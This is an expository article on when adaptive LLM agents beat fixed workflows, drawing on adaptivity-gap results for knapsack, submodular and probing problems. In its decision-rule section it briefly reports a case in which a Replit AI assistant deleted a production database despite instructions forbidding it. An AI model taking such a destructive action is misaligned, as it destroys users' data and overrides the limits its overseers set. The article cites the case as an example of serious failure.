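# When adaptive agent policies are worth their loss of predictability

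## The choice between a fixed plan and an adaptive agent

A fixed plan sets the steps of a task and their order before work begins, while an adaptive policy chooses each step after the results of the earlier ones are in. Operations researchers have long compared the two on problems such as scheduling jobs of uncertain length. The comparison now also matters to anyone who builds software on large language models (LLMs). A programmer can use an LLM for one step in a procedure that ordinary code controls, or let the LLM run the whole procedure, using each result to choose what to do next. An LLM that runs the procedure can cope with things its designer did not foresee, but for much the same reason it is harder to check in advance.

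### Policies and decision trees

A policy is a rule for picking the next step from everything observed so far. An observation is any result the rule may use, such as a test reading, an error message, or the time a job took. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, write a policy as a function from a record of the items already picked, and the observed state of each, to the next item. The policy stops when the function has no entry for the current record. One can draw any such policy as a decision tree, with a step at each fork and a branch for each possible result of that step.

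Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, give an example small enough to work through. Their problem is packing a knapsack with items of uncertain size, but it is also the problem of fitting jobs in before a deadline, which is easier to picture. Say a machine is free for one hour. There are three jobs, each worth 1 if it finishes in time, and the only way to learn how long a job takes is to run it. Job 1 takes 0.2 or 0.6 of an hour, with equal chances. Job 2 always takes 0.8. Job 3 takes 0.4 or 0.9, again with equal chances. The best policy is this tree:

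```
run job 1
 ├─ it took 0.2 → run job 2 (0.8)       2 jobs done, probability 1/2
 └─ it took 0.6 → run job 3
       ├─ it takes 0.4                  2 jobs done, probability 1/4
       └─ it takes 0.9 (too long)       1 job done,  probability 1/4
```

No fixed plan does better than running the jobs in the order 1, 2, 3. Job 1 always finishes, and job 2 fits after it only if job 1 was short, so this plan completes 1.5 jobs on average. The adaptive policy follows the same order unless job 1 takes 0.6. In that case job 2 cannot fit but job 3 has an even chance, so the policy switches to job 3, which raises the average to 1.75.

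A fixed plan is a policy that ignores its observations. As Dean and colleagues point out, the best adaptive policy never has a lower expected value than the best fixed plan, because it could always copy the plan. (The worst-case ratio between the two values, over a whole class of problems, is the adaptivity gap.) But this result assumes an ideal decision-maker that has the right probabilities and finds the best decision tree. A real system may read a result and react badly to it, or not at all, so it can do worse than the plan.

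A decision point is a place where a policy can look at results and choose how to continue. The tree above has one, after job 1. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) calls each of these points an "adaptive query" and counts them. A fixed plan has none, and a fully adaptive policy for *n* items has up to *n*. Designs with a small, stated number in between have limited adaptivity. Looking at results also uses resources. In the paper's recent example, the LLM prompt, each call and the tool use it triggers cost money and take time.

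### Adapting during a run without retraining

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and its context, the text it receives for the current call. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats these as two separate channels for adaptation. An adaptive policy needs only the context, so an agent can adapt without learning in the sense of changing its weights.

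*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a policy as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions, where the history at time *t* is the sequence of all observations, actions and rewards up to then. During a run, the map stays the same while its input grows. OpenHands, a coding agent studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), works this way. In each round, the model writes a response, the software carries out the tool call in it, and the entire conversation so far goes into the next prompt. The model can therefore open a different file because a test has just failed, even though its weights don't change.

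*Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most deployed agents have frozen weights because continual updates are costly and complicated. Its system keeps skills from past tasks in an external memory and retrieves them for new ones. This is a borderline case because the weights stay fixed, but an agent tested last month may behave differently today if its memory has changed. When checking such an agent, it is safest to treat the memory as part of what the agent observes.

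### Workflows and agents

The usual vocabulary for LLM systems comes from Anthropic's December 2024 post *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The post distinguishes workflows, in which code calls the model and its tools along a path set in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process and chooses its own tools. Some people also use "agent" for systems that follow a script, so "open-ended agent" is a clearer name for a model that repeatedly chooses its next action until it decides to stop.

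Workflows come in several patterns. Prompt chaining passes the output of one model call to the next, sometimes with a check in ordinary code between them. Routing sorts inputs by category and sends each to a matching branch, so a refund request and a technical question reach different prompts. The post recommends finding the simplest design that works and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. For many applications, one well-prepared model call is enough. Workflows offer predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks. Agents are suited to problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps or write out the path, but they cost more and their errors can compound.

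Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) still advises developers to start simple, but it now recommends first trying the task with a single agent, with the steps in its prompt, and splitting it into a multi-step workflow only if the agent cannot handle it reliably. In 2024, the simple design was more or less the same as the predictable one. Now the quickest design to build may be an open-ended agent, so starting simple may not produce a predictable system. Both posts draw on experience with customers' projects, and neither reports an experiment.

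Theorists call a plan fixed if none of its steps depends on the result of an earlier one. Many of the systems that engineers call "workflows" have steps that do, so they are not fixed plans in this sense.

| Design | In the theory | In Anthropic's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a set order, no result used on the way | fixed plan | workflow |
| Chain of model calls, each reading the last output | order fixed, content of each step adaptive | workflow |
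| Chain with a pre-written retry or branch | adaptive, with few decision points | workflow |
| Central model splits up the task during the run | adaptive | workflow ("orchestrator-workers") |
| Model picks every action until it stops | adaptive throughout | agent |

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM workflows, uses a third vocabulary that doesn't match either of the other two. It calls a system static if its structure is complete before deployment. By that definition, the instruction "if retrieval fails, retry once" is static, because a programmer wrote the branch beforehand. Under Dean and colleagues' definition, the same instruction makes the policy adaptive.

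A workflow made of model calls lies somewhere between the fixed plans and fully adaptive policies that theorists compare, and it may already contain the one decision point that brings most of the benefit of adapting. A proof that fixed plans do nearly as well as adaptive policies therefore does not show that workflows do nearly as well as agents.

### What a designer gives up

Predictability is how well one can tell, before a run, what the system will do and how it may fail. A fixed plan's outcome is still uncertain, but there is only one sequence of actions to inspect. An adaptive policy can have a different sequence for each combination of results it may observe. If it reacts to three possible results at each of ten decision points, there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences.

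A large decision tree is less worrying when a short rule generates it. Dean and colleagues describe a packing problem with two types of item in which the best policy, while both types last, is to use type A when the remaining capacity is an odd number and type B when it is even. Drawn as a tree, this policy has at least *n* choose *n*/2 leaves, which is 184,756 for twenty items. Nobody would check them one at a time, because one can reason about the rule directly. But an LLM agent's rule is spread over the model's weights, so anyone checking it has to rely mostly on samples of its paths.

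Cost is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models released in 2025 four times each on 500 software-repair problems and counted the tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models went back to view and edit the same files far more often. When asked to estimate their token use beforehand, the models systematically guessed too low, and the correlation between their estimates and actual use was at most 0.39.

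*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour as well as cost, running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same tasks five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run. Across runs, they tended to use the same kinds of action in a different order, which makes auditing harder and changes the ways a run can go wrong. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and hardly any on a more open-ended set of research and file-handling tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of reaching a solution.

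Adapting may account for only part of this unpredictability. An adaptive policy is supposed to act differently when it observes different things, but runs that start from the same point may also diverge because of the model calls themselves. If so, a fixed workflow built from the same calls would share some of that divergence. Neither study included a fixed workflow on the same tasks, so their figures measure how unpredictable agents are, but not how much predictability a designer would recover by fixing the steps.

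### The decision rule and a running example

An adaptive agent is a better choice than a fixed plan when its extra expected value exceeds the extra resources needed for verification plus the extra expected loss from serious failures.

Every term is a difference between two designs for the same task. The expected value is net of the tokens and time the runs use. Verification is any work, from testing to formal proof, that gives grounds to believe a system stays within its requirements. A serious failure is one whose harm far exceeds the value of one successful run. Rabanser and colleagues mention a well-known case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The first term must exclude serious failures to avoid counting them twice.

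Engineers often write the trade-off with fewer terms. Yue and colleagues offer a formula for comparing workflows that takes expected task quality and subtracts a weighted execution cost, which covers things like tokens, tool calls and delay. The formula has no separate term for the work of checking a design before anyone relies on it, and the average can hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well.

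The answer also depends on where the system will work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, they note, but unacceptable when it acts alone. In the conference talk *How to Build Effective AI Agents Without Overengineering Them*, Zhang (2025) similarly recommends agents for tasks that are ambiguous, valuable and hard to write out as a decision tree. Before granting autonomy, Zhang advises, a designer should ask how severe an error would be and how easily someone would discover it. Coding mistakes are relatively easy to discover because automated tests expose many of them.

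In a simple numerical example of the rule, a service has broken down, and the fault has one of three causes: A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, or C with probability 0.2. Each cause has its own repair, which doesn't fix the other two, and there is time to try only one. Success is worth 100 and failure 0. Under a fixed plan, the agent chooses the repair immediately, while under an adaptive policy it first gathers evidence, perhaps from a log file or a diagnostic test, and then chooses.

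This is a small example of automated diagnosis, one of the applications that Golovin and Krause treat at length. In automated diagnosis, there are several hypotheses about the state of a system, and tests rule some of them out. The limit of one repair is essential because without it, a fixed plan could try all three repairs in turn and be certain to succeed. The value of a look depends on how well it distinguishes the causes and how much time or other resources it takes, and the set-up specifies neither.

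For a real task it makes sense to begin with whatever is cheapest to find out, since an early answer can make the later work unnecessary:

1. Bound the gain. For some classes of problem there is a proven ceiling on what any adaptive policy can add to the best fixed plan.
2. Check that the task meets the assumptions behind the bound.
3. Estimate the gain for the task itself with value-of-information analysis, which works out how much the expected result improves when an observation is available before the decision.
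4. Try designs with only a few decision points.
5. Build the candidates and measure them, including whether the agent acts on what it observes.
6. Price the verification that each design would need.
7. Compare the gain with the costs, and decide.

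## Bounding the gain: problems where a fixed plan is nearly as good

An ideal adaptive policy always does at least as well as the best fixed plan. For several classes of problem, researchers have proved a limit on how much better it can do, and this limit holds for every problem in the class, whatever the probabilities. If the limit is low enough, a designer can rule out an adaptive design before building or measuring anything.

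### Defining the adaptivity gap

An instance is one fully specified problem, with its items, their values and all the probabilities. For an instance *I*, let ADAPT(*I*) be the expected value of the best adaptive policy and FIXED(*I*) the expected value of the best fixed plan. Dean and colleagues define the adaptivity gap of a class of problems as

```
gap  =  sup  ADAPT(I) / FIXED(I)      over all instances I in the class
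```

The supremum ("sup") is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. For minimization problems, the ratio is inverted, so a gap is never below 1.

If the adaptivity gap is 2, then on every instance some fixed plan earns at least half as much as any adaptive policy. In general, adapting adds at most (gap − 1) × FIXED(*I*), where FIXED(*I*) is what the best fixed plan earns on instance *I*. If the best fixed plan for a task earns 100 per run and the gap is 1.58, no adaptive policy can earn more than 158. If verifying the adaptive design would cost an extra 60 per run, and the design would be no better at avoiding serious failures, the designer can choose the fixed plan without analyzing the adaptive one further.

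A small gap can count against adapting, but a large gap can't show that adapting is worthwhile. The gap comes from the worst instance in the class, and the ratio for the task at hand may still be close to 1.

The definition also compares the best policies that exist, whether or not anyone could find them. A plan that a designer has written may earn far less than FIXED(*I*), and an adaptive policy could then beat it by more than the gap. Some of the proofs construct a simple fixed plan and compare it with the best adaptive policy, so their guarantee covers a plan that a designer can compute.

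### Packing a knapsack

The adaptivity gap first appeared in work on the stochastic knapsack, the problem behind the three-job example above. Item sizes are independent, and the policy can't remove an item it has packed. The first item that overflows the knapsack earns nothing and ends the process.

In the three-job example every job had the same value. Here is an instance with unequal values and a knapsack of capacity 1:

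| Item | Value | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances |
| B | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 |

The order A, B, C earns 2 for A, which always fits, and another 2 for B half the time, for an average of 3. The order A, C, B always earns 3, because A and C fit together even when A is large. No order does better. An adaptive policy packs A and then checks how much space is left. If A took 0.2, the policy packs B and finishes with 4. If A took 0.6, the policy packs C and finishes with 3. The average is 3.5, which is 1.17 times the value of the best fixed order.

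The adaptive policy improves on always packing A and C only by packing B instead of C when there is room. This adds 1 to the value half of the time, for an expected gain of 0.5.

Dean and colleagues found a less obvious instance in which the ratio comes close to 1.25. One item, the long shot, is worth 1 but has only a tiny chance ε of taking up no space, and otherwise overflows even an empty knapsack. The other two items are worth ε each. One always fills the knapsack, and the other is equally likely to fill it or take no space. The best policy starts with the item of uncertain size. If that item takes no space, the policy packs the full-size item and then tries the long shot. If it fills the knapsack, the policy tries the long shot next, because trying the full-size item would end the process. The expected value is 2.5ε, compared with just over 2ε for the best fixed order.

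Barak and Talgam-Cohen have since raised the largest known ratio to 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, using instances where the best policy gets nearly all of its value from at most two items. Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4. The exact gap is still unknown, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to use the upper bound of 4.

### Where the factor of 4 comes from

It may seem surprising that any such limit exists, since the best decision tree can be enormous. The proof avoids the tree by asking how much any policy could possibly try to pack. Give each item a mean truncated size, which is its average size when anything larger than the whole knapsack counts as 1. The argument then has four steps:

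1. In any run, the items that a policy tries to pack have a total truncated size of at most 2. Whatever fits adds up to at most 1, and the item that overflows adds at most 1 more.
2. The policy has to choose each item before learning its size, and earlier sizes reveal nothing about it. So the policy can't favour items that will turn out small. On average, the *mean* sizes of the items it tries also add up to at most 2.
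3. The policy therefore earns no more than one could earn by filling a knapsack of capacity 2 with items of exactly their mean size, cutting items into fractions where necessary. Call the value of the same exercise at capacity 1 the benchmark. Since the items with the most value per unit of size go in first, doubling the capacity at most doubles the value. The best adaptive policy earns at most twice the benchmark.
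4. A simple fixed plan earns at least half the benchmark. It sorts the items by value per unit of mean size and packs them in that order, unless one item would earn half the benchmark by itself, in which case it packs only that item.

Twice the benchmark divided by half the benchmark is 4. The last step requires a slightly tighter benchmark, which Dean and colleagues use. The plain one gives 32/7, or about 4.57. Here, each item's value is multiplied by its chance of fitting into an empty knapsack.

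The plan needs only two numbers for each item, its mean truncated size and its chance of fitting into an empty knapsack, so it is usable even when the full distributions are unknown. The guarantee improves when the items are small. If no item has a mean truncated size above ε, the plan achieves at least (1 − ε)/2 of the adaptive optimum. For jobs that each take at most a tenth of the available time on average, the adaptive optimum is therefore at most about 2.2 times the plan's expected value, instead of 4 times.

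Part of the factor of 4 probably comes from looseness in the proof. Suppose there are many items, each worth 1 and slightly bigger than half the knapsack. The upper limit in step 3 is then almost 4, but only one item fits and any fixed plan packs it, so the true ratio is 1.

### When an overflow loses everything

In a riskier version of the problem, an overflow forfeits the value of everything packed so far. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a drone that collects samples on a single battery charge and loses them all if the battery runs out during the mission. With a fixed plan, the agent now has to decide in advance when to stop as well as what to pack.

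With items A, B and C, packing A and then B now earns 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Packing A and C is still safe and earns 3. The adaptive policy never overflows, so it still earns 3.5 and the ratio doesn't change.

The difference is larger on other instances. If all the items are identical and an overflow forfeits only the last one, the best approach, adaptive or fixed, is to keep packing until the knapsack overflows. If an overflow forfeits everything, an adaptive policy can use the remaining space to decide whether another item is worth the risk, while a fixed plan has to set the number of items in advance. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that the gap for this version lies between 2 and 8.47.

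The proof of the upper limit starts with an ideal case, in which the items with the most value per unit of size include a group whose mean sizes add up to exactly one half. This group fits at least half of the time by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. The group is worth at least half the benchmark, so packing only this group earns at least a quarter of the benchmark, which is at least an eighth of the adaptive optimum. Real items rarely add up to exactly one half, so the plan chooses the best of three options: the group that falls just short, the next item by itself, or both together. This raises the factor from 8 to 8.47.

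The riskier version shows that looking at results can prevent serious failures as well as raise the ordinary value of a run, so the failure term in the decision rule may favour the adaptive design.

### Choosing items with diminishing returns

A much lower limit applies when the items have diminishing returns. A function *f* that gives the value of a set of items is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

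```
f(S + j) − f(S)  ≥  f(T + j) − f(T)      whenever S is contained in T
```

A function that assigns a value to each set of items is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value. In a typical example, a second sensor in a room adds less value than the first because the two cover some of the same area, but it doesn't lower the total.

*Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) studies the case where each item's contribution is random and independent of the others. For example, a sensor may turn out to be broken, which is discovered only after it is installed. The choice of items must satisfy a matroid constraint, such as "at most *k* items" or "at most one item from each category". For this class of problems, the adaptivity gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so some fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of the adaptive optimum.

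The instance that reaches 1.58 is an abstract covering problem, but it is easier to picture with sensors. Suppose we have a hundred sensors to install in ten rooms. Each sensor works with probability 1/10, and one working sensor covers a room. The best fixed plan puts ten sensors in each room. All ten in a given room fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the plan covers 6.5 rooms on average. The adaptive policy installs sensors in the first room until one works, then moves to the second, and so on. It covers 8.8 rooms on average, 1.35 times as many as the fixed plan.

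The ratio grows with the number of rooms. With 100 rooms, 10,000 sensors and a 1/100 chance that each sensor works, the fixed plan covers about 63 rooms and the adaptive policy about 96. In the limit, the fixed plan covers a fraction 1 − 1/e of the rooms and the adaptive policy nearly all of them.

To prove that no instance is worse, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use the probability *y*ᵢ that the best adaptive policy picks item *i*. OPT is that policy's expected value. The proof then considers a process that runs for one unit of time and chooses items without using earlier outcomes. In each short interval d*t*, it picks item *i* with probability *y*ᵢ d*t* and draws an outcome for it. If it draws the same item again, it keeps the better outcome.

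Suppose that this process has reached value *V*. Adding everything that the adaptive policy would pick would bring the value up to at least OPT on average. With diminishing returns, the separate contributions of those items add up to at least their joint contribution. The process picks the same items at the same relative rates, and independence ensures that their outcomes have the same distribution. Its expected value therefore grows at a rate of at least

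```
dV/dt  ≥  OPT − V
```

Since *V* starts at zero, this gives *V* ≥ (1 − 1/e) OPT by the end of the timed process. Picking each item at most once, with probability *y*ᵢ, does at least as well as that process. A standard rounding procedure then converts those probabilities into a fixed plan, a single set of items that satisfies the constraint, without lowering the expected value.

The 63% refers to the best fixed plan, which can be hard to compute. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to 63% in a reasonable time. A simpler greedy plan, which always adds the item with the largest expected contribution, is guaranteed to earn at least about 32% of the adaptive optimum. The greedy adaptive policy, which updates its estimates after each result, is guaranteed at least 50%, or 63% if the only constraint is the number of items. These are worst-case guarantees, so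 they don't show how much the two greedy methods would differ on an ordinary task.

Qiu and Singla (2022), in *Submodular Dominance and Applications*, extend the 1.58 bound beyond matroids. It holds for any constraint that allows a certain kind of random selection, in which including one item tends to make the others less likely to be included.

### Probing under a budget

Often the order of the steps matters too. A robot that surveys several sites has to travel between them, and some tests are possible only after others. In stochastic probing, a policy has a budget of time or tests for revealing random items, and it then uses the best of what it has found. The time or tests used are not subtracted from the value earned. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that if they are, the gap between adaptive and fixed plans can be arbitrarily large.

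Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, allow any restriction on the sequence of probes that always lets a policy stop early, so every initial part of an allowed sequence is also allowed. For independent items and a monotone submodular value, they prove the adaptivity gap is exactly 2.

Their fixed plan comes from simulating the adaptive policy in advance. Suppose there are three sites and enough time to survey two, and only a surveyed site is usable. Site 1 is worth 10 or 0, with equal chances. Site 2 is always worth 5. Site 3 is worth 20 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. The payoff is the value of the best site surveyed, which is a submodular objective. The best adaptive policy surveys site 1 first. If site 1 is worth 10, site 2 can't improve on it, so the policy surveys site 3 next. If site 1 is worth 0, the policy surveys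 site 2. The average payoff is 8.5.

To get a fixed plan from this policy, walk down its decision tree before surveying anything:

1. Start at the first item in the tree. Draw an imagined result for it, using the item's real probabilities.
2. Follow the branch for that result to the next item, and draw an imagined result there.
3. Continue to the end of the tree, and write down the items along the path.
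4. Discard the imagined results. Probe every item on the list, whatever the real results turn out to be.

In the example, a coin flip sets an imagined value for site 1, which determines the plan. If the imagined value is 10, the plan is to survey sites 1 and 3, which earns 8 on average. If it is 0, the plan is to survey sites 1 and 2, which earns 7.5. The two plans average 7.75, about 91% of what the adaptive policy earns. A plan loses value when the imagined result for site 1 differs from the real one, because the second survey is then the wrong follow-up.

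The proof that this method always keeps at least half the value works down the tree one item at a time. At the first item, let *I* be the imagined result and *R* the real result that the fixed plan will get, drawn independently from the same distribution. Since *I* determines the branch, it also serves as the result observed under the adaptive policy.

Suppose the adaptive policy keeps both *I* and *R*. The value function is monotone, so the extra result can't lower the policy's value. Because of diminishing returns, the two results together are worth at most the sum of their separate values, which on average is twice the value of *R*. So even with the extra result, the adaptive policy gains at most twice as much as the fixed plan at this item.

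Both then move to the branch for *I*. From here on, measure every later gain as an addition to *I* and *R* together. This is exact for the adaptive policy with its bonus. It is unfair to the fixed plan, which holds only *R* and might gain more from later items, but an unfair comparison is fine when the aim is to show that the plan does *at least* so well. The rest of the tree is now a smaller version of the same problem:

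```
adaptive policy  ≤  average of [ 2·f(R) + adaptive policy on the rest ]
fixed plan       ≥  average of [   f(R) + fixed plan on the rest ]
```

Repeating the argument at each item gives a factor of at most 2 for the whole tree. The method chooses its path at random, so some path must do at least as well as the average, and that path is a fixed plan.

This proof shows that the method keeps at least half of what any adaptive policy would have earned, not just the best one. A designer could therefore run an agent in a simulator, record its steps and replay them as a script. If the assumptions hold and the simulator's probabilities are right, scripts made this way would earn at least half as much as the agent on average. The designer would naturally record several and keep the best.

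The factor of 2 can't be lowered in general. Bradac and colleagues show this with a series of prizes in which each probe for the current prize succeeds with a small probability ε. Every probe also reduces the value of all later prizes by a fraction ε, because it forces the policy to skip ahead in the series. A fixed plan sets the number of probes for each prize in advance. More probes shrink the later prizes, but with fewer probes the plan often fails to win the current one. These effects cancel exactly, so every fixed plan earns at most 1. An adaptive policy moves on as soon as it succeeds and earns 2 − ε.

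Earlier proofs gave weaker limits. Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin (2015), in *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization*, also convert a decision tree into a fixed sequence, but their limit depends on the probabilities and weakens when some outcomes are rare. Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, proved a constant limit of 3 by an induction that handled a whole run of unsuccessful probes at once. Bradac and colleagues lowered the limit to 2 by handling one probe at a time.

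Their paper also covers kidney exchange, where returns need not diminish. Doctors test which donors and patients are compatible so that they can arrange as many transplants as possible. A compatible pair may be useless until a test finds another pair that frees up a donor, so a later discovery can add more than an earlier one. The gap for the number of transplants is still at most 4. *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing* (Patton, Russo and Singla, 2023) uses the same kind of argument for real-valued results, covering several common ways of combining them into one score. But *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) shows that when the rules about which results one may combine are arbitrary, the gap for *n* items grows roughly as the square of log *n*.

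### Why the gain stays small

Adapting helps when a result changes which step is best and switching to that step makes a large difference. Independence limits what a result can change. A broken sensor in one room shows that the room still needs a working one, but reveals nothing about the sensors still in the box. Similarly, the size of item A reveals how much space is left, but nothing about the sizes of B or C.

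Diminishing returns limit how much an adaptive policy can gain over a fixed plan. The items already chosen can make another item less useful, but never more useful. A fixed plan can therefore waste steps on what earlier steps already achieved, but it can't miss a step that became valuable because of an earlier result. In the example with ten rooms, about ten of the hundred sensors work on average under either policy. The fixed plan covers 6.5 rooms because about 3.5 of its working sensors are duplicates. Adapting can mainly save this waste, and the proofs show that the waste is never more than a fixed share of the total.

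Item values in the knapsack problem add up, so there are no diminishing returns in the strict sense. But packing an item can only reduce the chance that later ones will fit, which has much the same effect.

Both conditions fail when a step earns nothing by itself but reveals which later step will work, because its result gives information about the later steps and makes one of them more valuable.

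| Problem | Assumptions | Adaptivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, overflow loses the last item | Independent sizes | Between 1.37 and 4 |
| The same, small items only | Mean truncated sizes at most ε | At most 2/(1 − ε) |
| Knapsack, overflow loses everything | Independent sizes | Between 2 and 8.47 |
| Choosing items with random contributions | Independent outcomes; monotone submodular value; matroid constraint | e/(e − 1), about 1.58 |
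| Probing under a budget | Independent outcomes; monotone submodular value; stopping early always allowed | 2 |
| Probing for the largest number of matches | Independent outcomes; stopping early always allowed | At most 4 |
| Probing with arbitrary rules on combining results | Independent outcomes; any part of an allowed set is also allowed | Grows roughly as (log *n*)² |

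## Checking whether a bound applies to the task

Every limit in the table above depends on conditions such as independence. If a task breaks one of them, adapting may be worth far more than a factor of 2 or 4, and it would be a mistake to rule it out because of a theorem. Problems with very large gaps between adaptive and non-adaptive policies show which kinds of tasks to look for.

### One item that gives away the answer

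Asadpour and Nazerzadeh describe a problem with *n* boxes, one of which holds a prize worth *M*. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. We can think of one more item as a note with the number of the right box on it. The note itself is worth next to nothing. A policy may pick two items in total.

The best fixed plan opens two boxes and finds the prize with probability 2/*n*. An adaptive policy reads the number on the note, opens that box and always gets the prize. It is therefore at least *n*/2 times as likely to find the prize, which is 50 times with 100 boxes and 500 times with 1,000.

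The values in this problem are additive, and the only constraint is a limit on the number of items. Only the independence condition fails. If the number on the note were random, reading it would be useless and the ratio would be 1.

Each box is worth *M*/*n* on average before the policy reads the note, and one of them is worth *M* afterwards. Golovin and Krause define a stronger form of diminishing returns, adaptive submodularity, which rules out such jumps by requiring that the expected contribution of each remaining item never rise as the policy observes more. A problem can have diminishing returns in the ordinary sense and still fail this condition.

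Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how badly a problem fails it. For a given policy, they take each item's expected contribution if it were picked first, weight it by the chance that the policy picks the item at all, and compare the total with what the policy really earns:

```
        sum over items of  P(policy picks item) × (item's expected value alone)
γ = min ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
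                          expected value of the policy
```

The minimum is over all policies of the allowed length. With adaptive submodularity, γ is 1. In the box problem, the policy that reads the note picks each box with probability 1/*n*, and each box alone is worth *M*/*n*, so the numerator is about *M*/*n*. The policy earns *M*, so γ is about 1/*n*. Fujii and Sakaue prove that the gap is at most 1/γ when values add up, as they do here. This bound is about *n*, twice the true gap. When values don't add up, the bound also depends on how much the items overlap.

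### When dependence makes no difference

Dependent items don't always produce a large gap. In the earlier example with a hundred sensors and ten rooms, the sensors failed independently and the adaptive policy covered 1.35 times as many rooms as the fixed plan. Suppose instead that the sensors all come from one batch and are perfectly correlated, so either all of them work or none do. A fixed plan that puts one sensor in each room then covers all ten rooms or none. No adaptive policy can beat it, so the ratio falls to 1.

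Fujii and Sakaue analyze a case in between, where an advertiser picks *k* advertisements and at most one of the available advertisements can win over each customer. Seeing one fail therefore makes the others more likely to succeed. The gap is still at most 2*k*/(*k* + 1), which is less than 2.

Dependence between steps matters when the result of one step changes which of the remaining steps looks best. The note changes that choice completely. A failed sensor from a bad batch doesn't change it, because it makes all the other sensors look equally bad.

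### Reaching a target at the lowest cost

In the problems so far, a policy tries to earn as much as it can with limited resources. In a covering problem, it has to reach a set target at the lowest expected cost. A fixed plan here is an ordered list of items, and it stops when it reaches the target.

*Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorial and Stochastic Optimization* (Vondrak, 2005) gives an example in which the goal is to cover a target with *d* parts. One free item covers every part except one, which is equally likely to be any of them. For each part, there is also an ordinary item that costs 1 and always covers that part. The adaptive policy uses the free item, sees which part is missing and buys the item for it, for a total cost of 1. A fixed plan can also start with the free item, but it then has to buy ordinary items in a set order until it reaches the right one, which costs about 50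 on average when there are 100 parts.

The gap is this large even though the items are independent and coverage has diminishing returns. Those conditions keep the gap below 1.59 when the aim is to cover as much as possible with a limited number of items. Under that aim, the free item alone covers 99 of the 100 parts, and the missing part hardly matters. When the target is all 100, the plan has to keep adding paid items until the last part is covered.

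For independent items, *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) shows that the gap can grow in proportion to the target size, *Q*. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) proves that it grows no faster than *Q* log *Q*. For dependent items, even with a target of one unit, the best fixed order may cost roughly *s*/log *s* times as much as the best adaptive policy, where *s* is the number of possible scenarios for the items' combined results.

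Vondrak also shows that the gap falls to the order of log *d* if a policy can use the same item repeatedly and get a fresh random result each time. In the example, a second use of the free item would cover the missing part with probability 0.99. Retrying helps a software agent in the same way only if the result can change. A retry may succeed after a brief network problem but will fail if the password is still wrong.

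Golovin and Krause analyze a covering problem of the kind programmers face when they look for the version that introduced a bug. An old version works, the newest version fails, and there are 1,000 untested versions in between. The first faulty version is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 candidates. An adaptive policy tests the middle version, discards half of the candidates and repeats, so it needs at most 10 tests. Testing in a fixed order has to continue until it has covered both the first faulty version and the one before it, which takes about 501 tests on average even with the best order. The gap for this kind of search grows at least as fast as *n*/log *n*, even though the problem is adaptive submodular.

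### Rules about which steps go together

The gap can also grow when the items are independent and the aim is to earn as much as possible. Rubinstein and Singla prove this for probing problems with complicated rules about what a policy may inspect and which results it may combine.

A simplified version of their construction is a path through 50 forks. Each fork has 100 branches, and each branch has a 2% chance of holding a prize worth 1. A policy may inspect every branch at each fork it reaches, but it can collect only prizes that lie on a single path. The adaptive policy inspects the 100 branches in front of it and follows one that has a prize. It finds one at 87% of the forks and collects about 43 prizes. A fixed plan has to choose its path beforehand, so it collects one prize on average, and at most one more if it leaves the path to take a prize it sees on another branch.

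Finding a prize changes which other prizes are useful, because the policy can only combine it with prizes further along the same branch. But finding it reveals nothing about the prizes beyond other branches.

A real tree of this size would need a huge number of branches, so the gap would be small relative to the number of items. Rubinstein and Singla avoid this by reusing items in different parts of the tree, while ensuring that any two paths share few of them. They also arrange the prizes in layers, with the largest first. Prizes of a single size can produce a gap of only about log *n*, but the layers raise it to roughly (log *n*)², because the adaptive policy can settle the high-value choices before the smaller ones.

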